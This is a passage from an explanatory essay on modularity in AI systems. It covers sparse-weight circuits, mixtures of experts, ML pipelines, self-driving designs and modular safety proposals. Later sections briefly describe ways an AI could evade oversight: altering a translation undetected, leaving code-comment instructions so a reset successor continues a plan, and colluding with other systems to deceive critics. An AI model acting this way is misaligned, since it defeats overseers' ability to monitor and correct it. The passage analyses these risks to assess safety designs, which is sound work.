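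They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they learned a mask like those described earlier, but with one switch per node instead of one per weight. A switched-off node stays fixed at its average value over the training text. The remaining nodes form a pruned circuit that reaches a chosen loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

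The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with no limit on how many weights can be nonzero) that predicted code equally well. The researchers also ran both tests needed to show that a part contains a function. Each circuit could do its task with the rest of the network switched off, and removing the circuit from the intact network severely harmed performance on that task.

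The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer responds to an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines which closing mark the model writes.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list of values with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold to detect a list within a list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the threshold separates the two cases. After 100 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.02, and the model should close the nested list with just one bracket. Gao and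 colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then found it in the full model. The same kind of input also caused the error in dense models of similar ability. A tester who had only the model's outputs might not have thought to try very long lists.

A small circuit can still have many connections to the rest of the network. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges, but the circuit uses only nine. The bracket circuit's six main components have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and some smaller contributors that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Changing one of these components to correct how the model closes lists could therefore affect other functions. The circuits are much easier to understand than those in dense models, but they are not modules like those in the payroll program.

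### The price of sparsity

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better, because training can choose those weights from more possible positions. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

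Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Some of that computing power is wasted, for example on neurons that stop responding to anything during training, and better methods could reduce this waste. Even so, the researchers expect that sparse models will never be nearly as efficient as dense ones, and they rule out training the most capable models this way.

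The evidence about human understanding is narrower than the evidence for the 16-fold figure. It comes from three circuits that the researchers chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day to work out. In more complex tasks, a concept is often still spread across several nodes that also have other functions.

Sparse models might also help people understand existing dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. Changing a different signal in a second test had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges to study a narrow but important behaviour,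 such as deception, without interpreting a whole model.

### Explaining individual weights

The 20 tasks cover only a small part of what a model does, and a weight with a clear role in one task may do something different in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested whether a short description can predict when a weight matters across ordinary text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for where those changes occur, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark".

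They scored each rule by restoring the weight at only some positions. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the rise to 0.002, so the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.009, so those positions account for only 10%. The score is the smaller of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), which is 80%. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all positions. Without the second condition, a rule that always applied would pass without showing where the weight matters.

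The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights whose rule still passed reliably on ten new pieces of text.

| Model | Training text | Weights set to zero | Weights explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | Simple stories | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | Simple stories | none | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Varied text | none | 0.4% |

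The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable description. The higher figure for the code model may partly reflect how regular code is. (The range of 12 to 31% in the study's abstract comes from a different count.)

On the text used to write the rules, 12% of Pythia's weights passed, but far fewer passed on new text. This shows how easily a language model can find a plausible description for a weight that has no simple role. Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so they fall far short of a specification.

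### How a mixture of experts works

Mixtures of experts limit connections at a coarser level. In each transformer layer, the experts replace the usual feed-forward part. For each token, the router multiplies the token's list of numbers, x, by a matrix to get one score rᵢ for each expert, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs:

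y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over those k experts

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, only the first two experts run, and the output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. Engineers use this design mainly to save computation. A model with 14 billion parameters may use only one billion of them for each token.

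### Module collapse

Training the router together with the experts can lead to module collapse, in which the router ends up using only a few of them. *Modular Networks* (Kirsch, Kunze and Barber, 2018) explains that this collapse is often thought to be self-reinforcing. An expert that happens to get slightly more tokens at the start also gets more training, so its outputs improve and the router learns to send it still more tokens. Meanwhile, the other experts stay close to their random starting values.

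The usual remedy is an extra term in the loss that rewards even use:

n × Σ fᵢPᵢ

The load-balancing loss is n Σ fᵢPᵢ, where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four experts in equal use, the loss is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If one expert gets every token with a probability of 1, the loss is 4. Gradient descent reduces the loss by moving some tokens to the neglected experts.

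Kirsch and colleagues avoided collapse without such a term. For each training example, their method stores the best choice of modules found so far, compares it with a few alternatives, and keeps the best. It then trains the modules and the router for many steps before updating the choices again. On a small collection of text, a network that used one of 15 modules at a time had a perplexity of 230 (lower is better), compared with 247 for a network with a single fixed module and 423 for a common type of router. But on images, their method improved results only on the training examples.

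The balancing term prevents collapse, but it does not make the division between experts useful. Its value is the same whether one expert handles biology and another law, or one handles commas and another prepositions.

### Why standard experts fail alone

In practice, experts tend to specialize in things like commas and prepositions. For *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard mixture with 128 experts in each layer, eight of them active for each token, and grouped tokens by the experts they used. The groups had labels such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles". In Kirsch and colleagues' much smaller network, modules similarly specialized in numerals, the beginnings of sentences and the word "the".

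A maths question contains prepositions, articles and punctuation as well as numbers, so its tokens spread across most of the experts. If an engineer keeps only the 32 experts that maths questions use most, many tokens lose the experts trained to handle them. Wang and colleagues found that the standard model lost about ten percentage points of accuracy when they kept 25% of the experts and about 15 when they kept 12.5%. They measured this mainly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The full model scored 42.4%, and guessing among four options would score 25%, so a loss of 15 points leaves accuracy only slightly above chance. A more elaborate method of choosing experts did not prevent the decline.

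Load balancing can encourage this kind of specialization, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Large training runs divide each batch among many processors, and engineers often balance the experts separately on each processor, which may hold only a few documents. If all of those documents are about maths, the balancing term pushes the router to spread maths tokens across all the experts. However, Wang and colleagues' standard model apparently balanced its experts over many more documents, and the experts still specialized in surface patterns. The router also chooses experts separately for each token, and nothing in the loss rewards it for sending the words of one document to the same experts.

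### One pool of experts per document

EMO adds a rule that does this. The rule relies on most documents staying on one subject. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and selects the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool. It must then select every token's experts from that pool.

For example, suppose a layer has four experts, each document uses a pool of two (d = 2), and each token goes to one (k = 1). If the average probabilities for a document are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the pool is the first two experts. A preposition with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 would normally go to the third expert. Under the new rule it goes to the second, whose probability rises to 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.67, so the second expert has to learn to handle prepositions in this kind of document. The documents aren't labeled by subject, so the groups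 of experts come from training.

The rule concentrates each document's tokens in a few experts, so it conflicts with balancing over a few documents, which spreads those tokens out. Wang and colleagues therefore balanced the experts over many processors. Maths documents can then use their own experts, provided other documents use the rest. Balancing over small groups made training unstable.

They also had to vary the size of the pool. The table shows MMLU scores from shorter training runs, in which the pool either always had 32 experts or ranged randomly in size from eight experts to the full set.

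| Experts kept | Pool of 32 | Random pool size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29.6 | 33.7 |
| 16 | 34.4 | 36.4 |
| 32 | 36.6 | 37.0 |
| 64 | 35.6 | 37.7 |
| 128 | 33.6 | 38.1 |

With a fixed group size, the model did best with 32 experts and got worse with more, as if the experts had adapted to working in groups of that size. Every additional expert helped when the group sizes were random.

The final EMO model has 14 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Keeping only 25% of its experts lowered performance by about one percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about three. The same reductions lowered the standard model's performance by 10 and 15 points. To choose the experts for a subject, Wang and colleagues ran example questions through the model and kept the experts with the highest average probabilities in each layer, and five examples were enough. The groups of tokens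 now had labels such as "health, medical & wellness" and "news reporting".

These averages leave out MMLU's "other" category, which mixes subjects. In the shorter training runs, small groups of EMO's experts did worse on that category than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues regard this as a sign that the experts have specialized. It also means that a small group is useful only to someone who knows the subject of the questions in advance.

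### Whether the full model keeps up

Wang and colleagues say that the full EMO model matches a standard mixture. Their scores show a small loss on most tests:

| Test | Standard mixture | EMO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | −0.8 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | +0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 | −0.8 |
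| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 | −1.9 |

EMO scores about one point lower on average. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, since each model comes from a single training run. But in shorter runs, EMO was again slightly behind on the same four rows and ahead on MMLU, so the rule probably does hurt performance. On GSM8K, EMO gives about one-seventh fewer correct answers. "Nearly matches" would be more accurate, although a one-point loss is a small drawback compared with that of sparse weights.

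Engineers may be able to add some of this separation to an existing model. After the standard mixture had trained on a trillion tokens, Wang and colleagues applied the pool rule for a final 50 billion. With 32 experts, the resulting model scored 38.8 on MMLU, compared with 41.4 for EMO. The standard model would have scored roughly 32 if it had lost ten points, its average drop.

They also tried replacing part of EMO by taking out 32 experts, training them further, and putting them back without retraining the other 96. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the 32 experts did alone.

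### Domains fixed in advance

Earlier methods let people decide what each expert is for. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) describes one that starts with copies of a general language model, trains each copy separately on a different subject, and merges them into a mixture of experts. Someone with access to all the data must then train the merged model further.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed that last step so that organisations could contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each data owner starts from the same public model, adds one expert, and trains only that expert and its row of the router's matrix, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. The owners can then combine their experts in one model without training them together. The frozen public model works like an interface, since every expert was trained to work with it.

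Shi and colleagues compared several models on 24 tasks, using public text and three specialized datasets (maths, code and educational text):

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with final training on public data only | 40.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Standard mixture, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Standard mixture, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 |

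The comparison is unfair to *Branch-Train-MiX*, because its final training was meant to use all the data. When Shi and colleagues skipped training against a frozen partner, the average fell to 38.8, so the shared partner seems essential. FlexOlmo did slightly better than a standard mixture with the same computing budget, although Wang and colleagues argue that domains chosen by people limit a model's performance. FlexOlmo did worse than a standard mixture trained on all the data with twice as much computation.

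Fixed domains make the model less flexible. Someone has to decide whether a report on a medical lawsuit belongs with medicine or law, and a subject that nobody anticipated has no expert. But the data owners know what each expert learned from. In the basic version of FlexOlmo, a closed dataset affects only its own expert and one row of the router, so deleting these removes everything the model learned from that dataset. In EMO, any document may have influenced any expert, so deleting an expert is not guaranteed to remove everything the model learned from a particular dataset.

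Removing a dataset's influence from a model does not necessarily remove the related ability. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert from a larger FlexOlmo model, the score for writing news fell and scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The public model alone had scored 76.0 on writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full model. The public expert could already write news, so deleting the news expert leaves that ability in place.

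### Why modules could need less data

Separate parts may also make learning easier. Suppose a function has ten inputs, each with ten possible values. A complete table of the function has ten billion entries, and each additional input multiplies that number by ten. But if the function is a sum of ten parts that each depend on one input, ten tables of ten entries are enough, and each additional input adds only ten entries.

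Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, worked out a version of this argument for neural networks. They assume that the correct output has the form

y(x) = (1/√k) × Σⱼ yⱼ(Uⱼᵀx)

Here x is a list of m numbers. Each Uⱼ reduces it to a much shorter list of b numbers, each yⱼ is a function of that short list, and the output is the sum of the k results. The modular network has the same form. In this model, the number of training examples a network without modules needs grows exponentially with m, whereas the number a modular network needs does not depend on m if b is fixed. This is because each module only has to learn a function of b numbers.

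This result is stronger than the one in the table example, where the number of entries still grew slowly. It relies on treating each network's output as a linear function of its weights, so the weights of all the modules can be added into a single set. The assumption that the task is a sum of parts, each depending on a few inputs, matters more. It fails for a function like Simon's silent safe, which opens only when all ten dials are right, so the theory doesn't guarantee a saving there.

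When Boopathy and colleagues tested an ordinary modular network on a task built from sums of sine waves, it did worse than a network without modules, because gradient descent had trouble finding which inputs each module should use. They therefore chose the starting values of Uⱼ in a separate step, looking for values that let the modules fit the training data with the smallest weights. They reasoned that a wrong division makes the data harder to fit. This step improved the results and usually found the true modules. The number of examples needed still grew with m, contrary to the theory, which they again attribute to the difficulty of training.

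### Modularity and scale

Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI research relies too much on scale and should use more specialized modules. He estimates that a person would need 5,000 to 50,000 years to read the text used to train a current language model. He also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no design is best for every problem. But the theorem covers all conceivable problems, and the ones people care about may have enough in common for one general design to do well on most of them.

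The opposing view is that designed structure is unnecessary because a large enough network with enough data will learn whatever structure it needs. A division imposed by people may be wrong, and then the network has to work around it. Several results in this section fit that view. The plain modular network performed worse than the one without modules, EMO scored slightly below the standard mixture, and FlexOlmo scored below a mixture that had more computation and access to all the data. Salatiello himself reports that modular networks often fail to specialize and bring no consistent benefit when nobody knows the structure of the task in advance, as is the case with language.

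Designed structure can also help models scale. Engineers adopted mixtures of experts, for example, to build larger models. In Wang and colleagues' shorter runs, the standard mixture scored 37.5 on MMLU, while a dense model that used the same number of parameters per token scored 33.0.

The case for scale is mostly about performance. Even if larger models learn the structure they need, people may still be unable to test, replace or remove it piece by piece, just as they were with the standard experts. An engineer who wants separate parts for those purposes can accept a small loss in performance. EMO lost about a point at 14 billion parameters. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model close to the largest in use, so the loss at that scale is unknown.

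### Whether separable experts are understandable

An engineer can know that a group of experts handles questions about health without knowing how it answers them. In EMO, a quarter of the experts contain more than three billion parameters. An AI system produced labels such as "health, medical & wellness" by looking at which tokens used similar experts. These labels describe the text that passes through the experts, not the calculation inside them. Each expert still has dense weights, and nothing in EMO's training discourages superposition within an expert.

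The interfaces between the experts are wide too. Every expert reads and writes the transformer's full list of numbers, which has 4,096 entries in FlexOlmo. All subjects share the attention layers. In EMO they also share one expert that is always active, and the division by subject is clear only in the later layers, so early processing is largely common to all subjects.

The ablation studies found that ordinary language models hardly separate academic subjects, and EMO shows that training can change this. But a division by subject may be the wrong one for oversight. A tendency to deceive users, for example, could affect answers about medicine, law and cooking, so it might be spread across many groups of experts or sit in the parts they all share.

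Wang and colleagues suggest ways to use the experts without understanding them in detail. If a maths question strongly activates experts associated with creative writing, developers could treat the mismatch as a reason to investigate. This would not catch an error made by the maths experts. Developers might also switch off experts associated with gambling in a product for children, or restrict those for biomedical knowledge. EMO's main tests kept the experts for one subject and discarded the rest, which shows that a group is sufficient for its subject but not that the other experts are unable to do the same work. Before relying on switching off biomedical experts, a developer would have to remove them, train the remaining model on biomedical text, and see how quickly it regained the ability.

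Sparse weights have nearly the opposite strengths. People can trace a sparse circuit step by step, but its nodes have many connections to other functions, and the models are small and need a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues propose combining the two approaches in a mixture of experts with sparse weights. Because each token would use only some of the experts, they expect the combined model to run more efficiently and to allow more non-zero weights before functions start to share them.

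## Building systems from separate learned components

Engineers can also keep functions apart by training several models and connecting them. A voice assistant might use one model to turn speech into text, a second to work out what the user wants, and a third to speak the answer. Engineers choose what passes between the models, so the system has designed interfaces even if the functions within each model aren't cleanly separated. But a model trained on another model's output also adapts to that model's mistakes.

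### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience maintaining such systems at Google to explain why changes to one part often affect others. In ordinary software, engineers keep changes local by enforcing boundaries between parts. They use machine learning when they can't express the behaviour they want without relying on data, so they have no exact specification with which to enforce those boundaries. The paper gives examples and warnings but doesn't measure how often such problems occur.

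If engineers change one input to a model and retrain it, the model may start to use all its other inputs differently. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model estimates a room's temperature from two thermometers with independent errors of the same typical size. The best estimate gives each a weight of 0.5. If someone replaces the first thermometer with one whose typical error is half as large, the best weights become 0.8 and 0.2, so the second thermometer loses more than half its influence even though it hasn't changed. Changing the training settings or the selection of data can have the same effect.

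A group of models that decides by majority vote can get worse when one of the models improves. Suppose three models each get 10 of 100 cases wrong, and no two are wrong about the same case. The majority is then right every time. Engineers retrain the first model, and it now gets only six cases wrong, but the second model also gets those six wrong. The majority now makes six mistakes. Sculley and colleagues warn of this because voting often works well only when the models' errors are unrelated.

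### When a correction does harm

Suppose a taxi company has a model that always predicts journey times four minutes too low. The company also wants to tell air passengers when they will reach the check-in desk, which is a ten-minute walk from where the taxi stops. To save work, its engineers train a small second model that takes the first model's prediction and adds a correction. The second model learns from past trips to add 14 minutes, ten for the walk and four for the first model's error.

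For a journey that takes 30 minutes, the first model predicts 26 and the second correctly predicts 40. Then the first model's team removes its bias. The first model now correctly predicts 30 minutes, but the second predicts 44. The table shows the error in the predicted arrival at check-in for each combination.

| | Second model adds 14 | Second model adds 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First model four minutes low | correct | four minutes too early |
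| First model corrected | four minutes too late | correct |

If the company starts with the combination in the top left and tests one change at a time, each change makes the arrival times worse, so the company may reject both changes. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. They call a chain of models that correct one another a correction cascade. A longer chain is harder to change because every later model has adapted to the ones before it.

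Retraining both models together would solve the problem only if the engineers know about every model that uses the predictions. Suppose the company also logs its predicted journey times, and someone in the pay department has used the log to train a model that flags drivers who take too long. That model has learned that honest drivers take four minutes longer than predicted. After the predictions are corrected, a driver who adds four minutes to every trip looks normal. Sculley and colleagues call such a model an undeclared consumer, and recommend restricting access to a model's outputs so that its makers know who uses them.

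As another precaution, engineers can keep a frozen copy of the old model until they have checked the new one with everything that depends on it. The copy may go out of date, and someone has to maintain both versions. The company could also avoid the cascade by giving the first model enough information to recognise airport trips or by training a separate model for them.

In Parnas's index program, programmers could rewrite the line-storage module because the other modules relied only on its functions' specified behavior. The taxi company's interface also keeps the same format, a number of minutes. But the second model learned from the first model's predictions, so the first model's error became an undocumented part of the interface. Sculley and colleagues suggest labeling each prediction with the model that produced it and information on how to use it. The second model's makers could then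 at least detect that the first had changed.

Models can also affect each other without exchanging any data. If one model selects the products on a web page and another selects the reviews, improving the first changes what visitors click on, and the second learns from those clicks. The same can happen between two companies whose models trade on the same stock market, as Sculley and colleagues note, even though a diagram of either company's system would show no connection to the other.

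### Pipelines and end-to-end driving

Makers of self-driving cars have to decide how much of the system to divide this way. In a pipeline, a perception model turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects, with the type, position and speed of each. A planner then uses the list to choose a path. In an end-to-end system, a single network turns the sensor data into driving actions.

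The list of objects lets engineers test the two parts separately. They can compare the list with recordings that people have labelled. They can also test the planner on invented lists, such as one with a cyclist who suddenly swerves, without producing realistic camera images. A guard can check the planned path against the list. After a crash, investigators can look for the part that failed. In the Uber accident described earlier, they could tell that the car had detected the pedestrian and that the problem was its changing labels for her.

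But the list contains only what its designers chose to include. An entry for a pedestrian standing still 12 metres ahead may not show whether she is looking at the car or at her phone. The list can also leave out the perception model's uncertainty. Suppose the model puts the chance that a child is standing behind a parked van at 40%, and the list includes only objects with a chance above 50%. The planner then receives no information about the possible child, although a careful driver would slow down. Engineers can add the direction of a person's gaze or the model's confidence to the list, but every addition gives testers more combinations to cover, and some useful cues may have no name. An end-to-end network can learn to use such cues without anyone listing them.

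Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla scrapped its older code for an end-to-end design after finding it "really difficult" to codify human values. A planner has to make many such value judgements, including how long to delay its passengers to give a cyclist more room. The article adds that people exaggerate the contrast with Waymo, which many assume still relies on handwritten rules. EMMA, a Waymo research model, turns camera data directly into planned paths but also outputs objects and road layout elements.

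Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar compromise. The components exchange embeddings, lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training, and training signals can pass back through the whole system. The model also produces compact descriptions of objects and roads. A diagram by Tsui (2026) in *ML at Waymo* shows that the component that generates driving actions receives both objects and embeddings.

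In this design, engineers can infer less about the planner from the list of objects than they could in a strict pipeline. A pipeline's planner has no information about a pedestrian who is missing from the list, but a planner that also receives embeddings may react to her. It may also ignore someone who is on the list. The ablation studies found the same gap between the information researchers can read from a network and the information the network uses. Engineers can still check the planned path against the list, since this doesn't require knowing how the network chose the path. The blogger bengravell, summarizing Waymo's post in *Waymo AI*, mentions a separate safety validator for the driving model and presumes that it is not learned.

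The three main parts of Waymo's system may also share weaknesses. Waymo builds the driver, the simulator that tests it and the critic that evaluates its driving on the same foundation model. If that model has learned to overlook an unusual kind of obstacle, the driver might hit it, the simulator might never generate it, and the critic might not detect the mistake. This example is hypothetical, but the same difficulty arises when several programs written to one specification fail on the same inputs.

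### Evidence on safety

Tsui reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, with 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The figures cover crashes that set off an airbag, injure someone, or cause serious injury or death. They come from Waymo, which has an interest in looking safe. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, presents the company's account of its technology as an attempt to build trust after its cars were involved in several incidents that killed pets.

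Even if the figures are accurate, they compare one company's cars with human drivers. They can't show how much of the difference comes from the structured outputs, because Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, and the company chooses where they operate. Comparing Waymo's crash rate with Tesla's wouldn't isolate the effect of the structured outputs either, since the two companies differ in more than their software. A fair test would compare a pipeline with an end-to-end network trained on the same data, using cars with the same sensors on the same roads.

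### The bitter lesson and the need for evidence

The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the best-known case against designed structure in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helped at first, but that general methods that could use more computing power later overtook these systems. By this argument, a list of objects is one more human idea about how to solve a problem, and a large enough network will learn something better. Ought, a research organisation that favours structured systems, concedes much of this in its 2022 essay *The spectrum*. It acknowledges that end-to-end systems have replaced structured ones in image recognition and language processing, and that nobody knows how to make structured systems competitive on standard tests.

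Some developers of self-driving cars reply that good performance isn't enough. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, because even the best models with trillions of parameters hallucinate. Waymo benefits if others believe this because, as Axios points out, its head start would be an advantage in a long and expensive race.

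Bloomfield and Rushby, who do not sell cars, reach a similar conclusion from the requirements of safety engineering. Sutton's argument is about which methods perform best, but certifiers need evidence that a car's serious failures are rare enough. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without human drivers. Even if a particular kind of accident had never happened in those miles, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that it happens less than once in about 67 million miles. Certifiers therefore want evidence from the car's design as well as from driving.

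A pipeline provides only some of that evidence. Engineers can specify how a planner should respond to a given list of objects, but they have no such specification for the perception model. Dividing the system mainly helps with the components after perception and with guards that don't depend on perception.

### Services with limited tasks

Some researchers hope that dividing AI systems into limited parts would keep even very capable systems under human control. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes getting general abilities from many AI services instead of from one agent with its own goals. Each service would have a bounded task, such as translation, vision or planning, and some would develop new services.

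Drexler expects each component to remain opaque and places the checks at its boundaries. Developers can limit what information a component receives, how much computing power it has, and whether it remembers anything between tasks. A component can't pass on information that it never had and can't infer, however it encodes its messages. Overseers can also monitor which services a system uses. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so a request to a service that can synthesise neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

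These checks could miss harm that a service does with information it needs for its job. Drexler accepts that good translation requires broad knowledge of the world, so developers can't keep a translation service safe by limiting its knowledge. The service could change the meaning of one clause in a contract while its inputs, memory and requests to other services all looked normal. Someone would have to compare the translation with the original to catch the change. Drexler also warns that several services together might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed, and calls for more research on how to prevent this.

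He thought developers would prefer separate services for practical reasons too. He found it implausible that training a single system end to end would be the best way to produce both witty conversation and skilful driving. A network trained only on roads would rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common on playgrounds, so a driving system would do better to draw on a broader model of how people behave.

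Language models have since weakened this argument, because one network can now converse, translate and write programs. In a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler acknowledged that language models were far from anything he had anticipated, but thought his abstract model still fitted well. General models make narrow services harder to build. A company can create a translation service by instructing a general model to translate, but the model keeps its other abilities, so the service is limited only by the model's instructions and access.

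### Supervising each step

Ought's proposal distinguishes two ways to train the parts. Developers can supervise outcomes, by adjusting a system until its final results are good, or supervise the process, by judging whether each step is right. Supervising the process is especially useful when nobody can observe the outcome for years, as with a long-term forecast.

One of Ought's examples is a system that advises someone on whether to take iron supplements. It first clarifies the question and searches for relevant studies. It then checks whether each study addresses the question, is a randomised trial and has a low enough risk of bias. It discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. Developers could train a separate network for each step on examples from people, and a reviewer could check any step without waiting to see what the supplements do.

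A system can have separately named parts that a person may still be unable to interpret. MuZero, a system that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has one network that represents the position on the board, another that predicts how it will change, and a third that estimates its value and chooses moves. Training adjusts all three together to win games and to be consistent with one another. The numbers that pass between them therefore need not describe anything a person would recognise as a position, even though the second network looks like a model of the game that a person could inspect.

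Ought expects the same pressure on any system that starts with meaningful parts. Developers can almost always improve a given score by training the parts together, which "messes with the meaning of the components". Suppose one network writes search queries and another summarises the results. If training rewards the first network for queries that lead to highly rated answers, it may learn to write strange queries that retrieve pages the second network summarises well. A reviewer could then no longer judge the queries by reading them.

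Ought suggests resisting this pressure by having one part of the system review proposed changes and reject any that would blur the parts' roles. Ought admits that this would protect only the system that contains the reviewer. Competitors could still train their systems end to end. Ought also admits that the proposal assumes a fairly clear line between parts that have a definite role and parts that don't.

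Even if every part keeps its role, the combined result can be wrong. If six steps are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all six will be right only 74% of the time. A step may also be missing. If journals mostly publish trials in which iron supplements helped, the system could find every published trial, assess each one correctly, and still overestimate the benefit, because no step looks for unpublished trials. Checking each step more carefully would not solve this, which is another case of correct parts making up an unsafe system.

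Reviewers can also be fooled by steps that look right. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that people now also call the approach MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The supervisor considers the long-term consequences of each step, while training rewards the system only for the supervisor's approval. This removes the reward for a hidden plan whose benefit comes many steps later, but training can still reward the system for making a single bad step look good.

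### Assembling modules for one task

The essay *Modularity and assembly*, subtitled "AI safety via thinking smaller", proposes bringing parts together only while a task requires them. It draws on Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which argues that complex systems will eventually have accidents, and that tight coupling lets one failure set off others. In a nuclear fuel plant, for example, staff can reduce the danger of an accidental chain reaction by bringing together only as much enriched uranium as they need for the next fuel rod.

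Developers could start with a less capable AI model, add specialised modules for each task, and remove them afterwards. They would test each module against its own safety requirements, which would be stricter for more dangerous abilities, and pause between modules to look for signs of trouble. Some tools for this already exist, such as low-rank adaptation, which changes a model's behaviour with a small set of extra weights that engineers can swap in and out.

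The essay also suggests regularly resetting a model's context or weights, so that it has no time to carry out a long plan. It cites the precedent of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in long conversations until Microsoft limited sessions to five turns. That case supports keeping conversations short, but it provides little evidence about whether resets would stop a plan, because the chatbot seems to have become confused rather than followed one.

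Testing modules separately leaves their combinations untested. Developers can test ten modules with ten sets of tests, but a task that uses three of them could involve any of 120 combinations. A chemistry module and a module for ordering supplies might each be harmless alone but dangerous together, and separate tests would not reveal the danger. A checkpoint between the two could help if it evaluates what they are doing together as well as the format of each module's output.

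Resets can also fail, because under the essay's scheme developers give the unfinished project to the new version of the model, and anything the old version wrote into it survives. A code comment could contain instructions for the next version. Even without a message, a new version retrained on similar data may make similar choices and continue the plan from the state of the work.

One variant keeps a large shared network and swaps only the small "heads" that produce its output. This takes fewer resources, but most of the knowledge stays in the shared network, so removing a specialised head would not necessarily remove the ability, as with the news expert in FlexOlmo. The essay warns that networks may not separate cleanly and that modules may work less well in combination. It also acknowledges that modularity doesn't solve the problem of giving AI systems acceptable goals, and recommends using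 it alongside other methods.

### Several agents at once

The proposals so far depend on some parts of a system catching the faults of others. This fails if the parts cooperate to deceive people. Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile and that designers can prevent it. They can use many different systems with separate information and opposing objectives. For example, several systems could propose answers while others look for flaws in them. Designers can also set up the systems so that a deception fails if any one of them doesn't cooperate, and have each system make only one decision, with no memory of earlier ones.

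Suppose ten such critics each miss half of all deceptive answers. If their misses are independent, only about one deceptive answer in 1,000 gets past all ten. But if a tenth of the deceptive answers exploit a weakness that all ten share, about one in ten gets through even if the critics don't cooperate, and adding more critics with the same weakness doesn't help.

The programming experiments by Ron and colleagues and by Nogueira and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that language models often share weaknesses, though voting still helped. The experiments measured mistakes, not deception. They support Drexler's advice to use diverse systems, but also suggest that models from different companies may be less diverse than they look.

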